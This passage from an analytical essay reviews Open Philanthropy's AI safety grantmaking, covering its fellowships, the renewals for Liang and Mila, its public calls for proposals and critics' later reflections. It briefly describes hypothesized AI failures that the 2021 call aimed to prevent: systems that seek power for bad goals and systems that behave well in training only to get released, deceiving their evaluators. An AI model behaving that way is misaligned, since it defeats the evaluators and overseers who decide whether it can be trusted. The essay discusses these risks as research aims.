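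The foundation had hoped to understand its impact in one or two areas much better by 2020. Karnofsky thought it was starting to do so in criminal justice and farm animal welfare, where results come sooner. In 2020 it put impact evaluation aside, partly because of staff changes and partly because it preferred to look for new causes. He did not expect significant progress in 2021 either.

Open Philanthropy did test another part of the argument in public. In 2019 it began "worldview investigations" into debatable beliefs that influenced its choice of causes. The staff started with several questions about AI risk, but the work was so slow that they narrowed it to whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. By early 2021 they had published reports on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and on when transformative AI might arrive.

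The foundation had good reason to study when the technology would arrive, since Karnofsky had said in 2016 that AI would be a lower priority without the 20-year estimate. But a better estimate of the timing cannot show whether funding professors helps anyone prepare. After Muehlhauser's case studies, the foundation published no comparable investigation of whether philanthropists can speed up the growth of a useful field.

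None of the annual reviews for 2018, 2019 and 2020 announced a change in strategy for technical AI grants, though their highlights varied. In 2018 the largest AI grant went to launch a policy research center at Georgetown University, and for 2019 Karnofsky mentioned MIRI, Ought and the fellows. For 2020 he highlighted several grants for adversarial robustness, the first technical research topic named among the AI highlights in these three reviews. A short list of highlights is poor evidence of a strategy, so the 2020 review does not establish that robustness had become the priority.

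### Dewey leaves and the fellowship ends

Open Philanthropy's page for the 2021 class of fellows still lists Dewey as grant investigator, but he had left his job as programme officer by May 2021, when the foundation gave him $175,000. Open Philanthropy said he planned to summarise existing research and investigate possible projects, so that junior researchers could see how to contribute. In 2022 it gave him another $175,000, which it said was partly for a website explaining the risks of AI and partly for further work on proposals for safety experiments.

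The foundation did not say why he left. He had evidently not given up on bringing people into the field, since his new work had the same aim. But the faculty grants had depended on his long conversations with professors, and the foundation would have needed someone else with the time and knowledge to hold them.

The fellowship continued for one more class after he left. Open Philanthropy was still inviting applications in October 2021, and in 2022 it chose eleven fellows, more than in any earlier year, at a cost of about $1.84 million. That is the last class on its list. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained why it stopped, but a shortage of good applicants is an unlikely reason, given the size of the last class.

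In that class, six of the eleven descriptions published by Open Philanthropy mention aligning AI with what people want or value, compared with only two of the 25 for 2018 to 2020. Five of the eleven students also held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which paid half their costs. The foundation may have begun to favour students already committed to AI safety, or ambitious students may have become more willing to use the word "alignment".

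According to the same descriptions, at least four of the eleven had ties to Russell or his center. Russell and Dragan advised Cassidy Laidlaw, while Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Lauro Langosco had interned or done research at the center. The foundation hoped for this kind of result when it funded the Center. Some of these students probably went there because they were already interested in AI safety, so the Center cannot take credit for all of them. The foundation also chose the fellows itself, and it may have favoured applicants from a place it knew.

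### Second awards for Liang and Mila

In November 2021 the foundation gave Liang $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year than before. It hoped the money would speed up technical progress and "help to build a pipeline for younger researchers". It had said in 2017 that renewal would depend partly on how well Liang's programme brought students into the field, so the decision suggests staff were reasonably satisfied. They did not publish the advisers' evaluation or say how many students had stayed in the field.

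In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute, now called Mila, $2 million over two years and described the purpose only as AI safety research. This grant is even harder to interpret. The 2017 grant was due to run out in 2021, and by 2024 Bengio had come to see the risks as urgent, so Open Philanthropy would have had good reason to support him then even if it had no opinion about the earlier grant.

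A foundation can renew a grant for reasons that have little to do with the grant's results. Staff already know the researcher, ending support can leave students without money, and the next project may be better than the last. Ajeya Cotra, who took charge of the foundation's technical safety grants in late 2023, told 80,000 Hours that she did not require herself to understand and defend renewals on their technical merits. She tried to decide fairly quickly, relying more on whether the researcher had a good record and seemed to share the goal of preventing an AI takeover.

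Her account covers a later period than Liang's renewal, but it shows how weak the evidence from a renewal can be. Suppose the foundation renews 80% of grants that brought new people into the field and 60% of grants that did not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a grant had worked should raise that estimate only to 57% on learning that it was renewed. A grant can also work well even if part of the original reasoning was wrong. For example, Liang's students might have done excellent research on language models even if none of the four topics he proposed in 2017 mattered much.

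### From open agendas to public calls

On 28 October 2021, five months after Dewey's first grant as a former employee, the foundation published a call for research on alignment in deep learning systems. Anyone could apply, but only for work on specified topics.

| | Faculty grants, 2017 | Request for proposals, 2021 | Request for proposals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Long conversations with staff | Public call | Public call |
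| Topics | Largely open within AI safety | Four named directions | 21 research areas |
| Size | $1.3 million to $2.4 million over four years | Up to $1 million over two years | Many sizes, from money for access to AI models to funding for new organisations |

Open Philanthropy's 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* covered four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI systems truthful and honest. Bergal and Beckstead first set out their own views of the danger in it, because they thought researchers who understood those views would do more useful work. They worried about systems that acquire undesirable goals and seek power to achieve them. Applicants had to explain how a successful project would help prevent this, and the foundation promised to examine their explanations critically.

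This partly addressed the foundation's 2017 worry about relabelling in open calls, because applicants need more than the right vocabulary to explain how a project would stop a system from deceiving its evaluators. But a clever applicant can still write a convincing paragraph, and staff learn less from a proposal of two to five pages than from weeks of discussion.

To keep in touch with grantees, the foundation also began requiring a three-page report every six months, although Davis had found in 2018 that detailed reports were of little use for hits-based grants. Reports take less staff time than regular calls when there are many grantees. The foundation would not renew individual projects, but it might invite researchers who did outstanding work to apply for something larger.

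Naming directions suggests that staff trusted their own judgement about topics more than Dewey had. He may still have been right to leave agendas open, since by 2021 the foundation could point to particular problems in large language models that nobody could have studied in 2017. The staff also had help from Steinhardt, whom Bergal (2021) credits in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* as a co-author of the direction on measuring risks. The foundation also asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, to comment on a draft, although it told them in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy’s AI alignment RFP* that it was unlikely to add or remove directions.

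Reliability was not one of the four, but the description of the danger still covered part of it. Bergal and Beckstead wanted to prevent, among other failures, "competent misgeneralization", in which a system outside its training conditions keeps its abilities but pursues a bad goal. A more sophisticated system might behave well in training just to get itself released. Both are failures under new conditions, which reliability research studies. The foundation was also still funding robustness research, and its newsletter that summer reported grants to MIT and the University of Tübingen for this work (Open Philanthropy, 2021).

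The foundation was also still funding professors. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports grants totaling $16.6 million, more than all the main technical grants to universities from 2016 to 2020 combined. Of the 24 recipients it names, 23 worked at universities or similar academic institutes. They included Michael Wellman of Michigan, one of Russell's original collaborators, and Ruth Fong, a former fellow who had moved to Princeton and still worked on interpretability.

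So the foundation kept funding academics but changed the terms. In 2017 Dewey paid professors to spend time working out what they might do. Four years later, a public call attracted enough good proposals to fund two dozen researchers, which mildly supports the field-building argument. However, growing interest in language models could explain much of this change, and so could the offer of up to $1 million.

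Later calls for proposals narrowed and then broadened. Cotra's call of late 2023 covered tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, and she described it as by far the narrowest and most carefully justified technical call the foundation had made. It led to about $25 million in grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas. Applicants again had a lot of choice, but they had to choose before the award, whereas Liang and Bengio could change direction afterwards.

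Staff time constrained all of these arrangements. Shortly before the 2025 call, Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical grantmaking team, wrote that the foundation's capacity to make grants had limited its technical safety funding. When staff looked for missed opportunities, they were also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. That is somewhat disappointing after almost a decade of field-building, although a larger field can still have few such projects if other funders and companies have already hired the best people.

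### Looking back on the reasoning

Cotra's interview is the most detailed public reflection by anyone who ran these grants, though it concerns a later period. She argued that a grantmaker should understand the research well enough to defend a decision, instead of spreading money around and relying on advisers. In her experience, this let her work with researchers on the version of their idea that best served her goals, much as Dewey had tried to do. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas with less effort, and she said her attempt to run the whole programme this way was "not a wild success".

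Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, criticized the foundation more harshly in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He believed that it had expected advanced AI too late and underestimated the danger, and that these beliefs had controlled its funding. A former researcher at Russell's center agreed that around 2020 the foundation's estimates were roughly a median of 30 years until advanced AI and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought these views had made little difference to technical grants, because funders concentrate on the scenarios they can most easily influence, which are those where AI comes soon. Dewey's habit of asking whether a grant would help within 20 years supports this argument.

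The researcher considered it one of the foundation's biggest strengths that it paid attention to short timelines early, when very few people took them seriously. He had worked at a center it funded, so he was not a neutral judge, but the foundation's published plans from 2016 support him on this point. Acting early on a 10% chance looks much better now than it did to most machine learning researchers then. That supports the decision to start, but it does not show whether professors were the right people to fund.

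Yudkowsky also suspected that grantees learned to say what the foundation wanted to hear. But the former researcher recalled that someone from the foundation once refused to give him their view on a question because they did not want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". He found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to copy anyone. The refusal may have protected their independence, but it also prevented the kind of exchange that close contact was meant to allow. In 2021 Bergal and Beckstead published their views and asked applicants to address them, which risked encouraging applicants to repeat those views.

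Karnofsky also changed his position on taking advice from friends. In 2016 he thought a rule against it would do more harm than good. When he left the foundation in April 2024, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that it would benefit from less confusion about his part in its funding decisions, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. By then he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. His departure suggests that the disclosures he relied on in 2016 no longer seemed sufficient, though it does not show that friendship had distorted the early grants.

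Neither he nor Dewey seems to have published an assessment of the faculty grants. Open Philanthropy's October 2024 list of its staff's most notable writings on AI covered risks, timelines and alignment but included no review of the early grants' results. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that the foundation's early grants were now old enough for it to see "material signs" of impact. But he was describing ten years of giving across all its causes, including the farm animal campaigns, where staff could count the companies that had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens.
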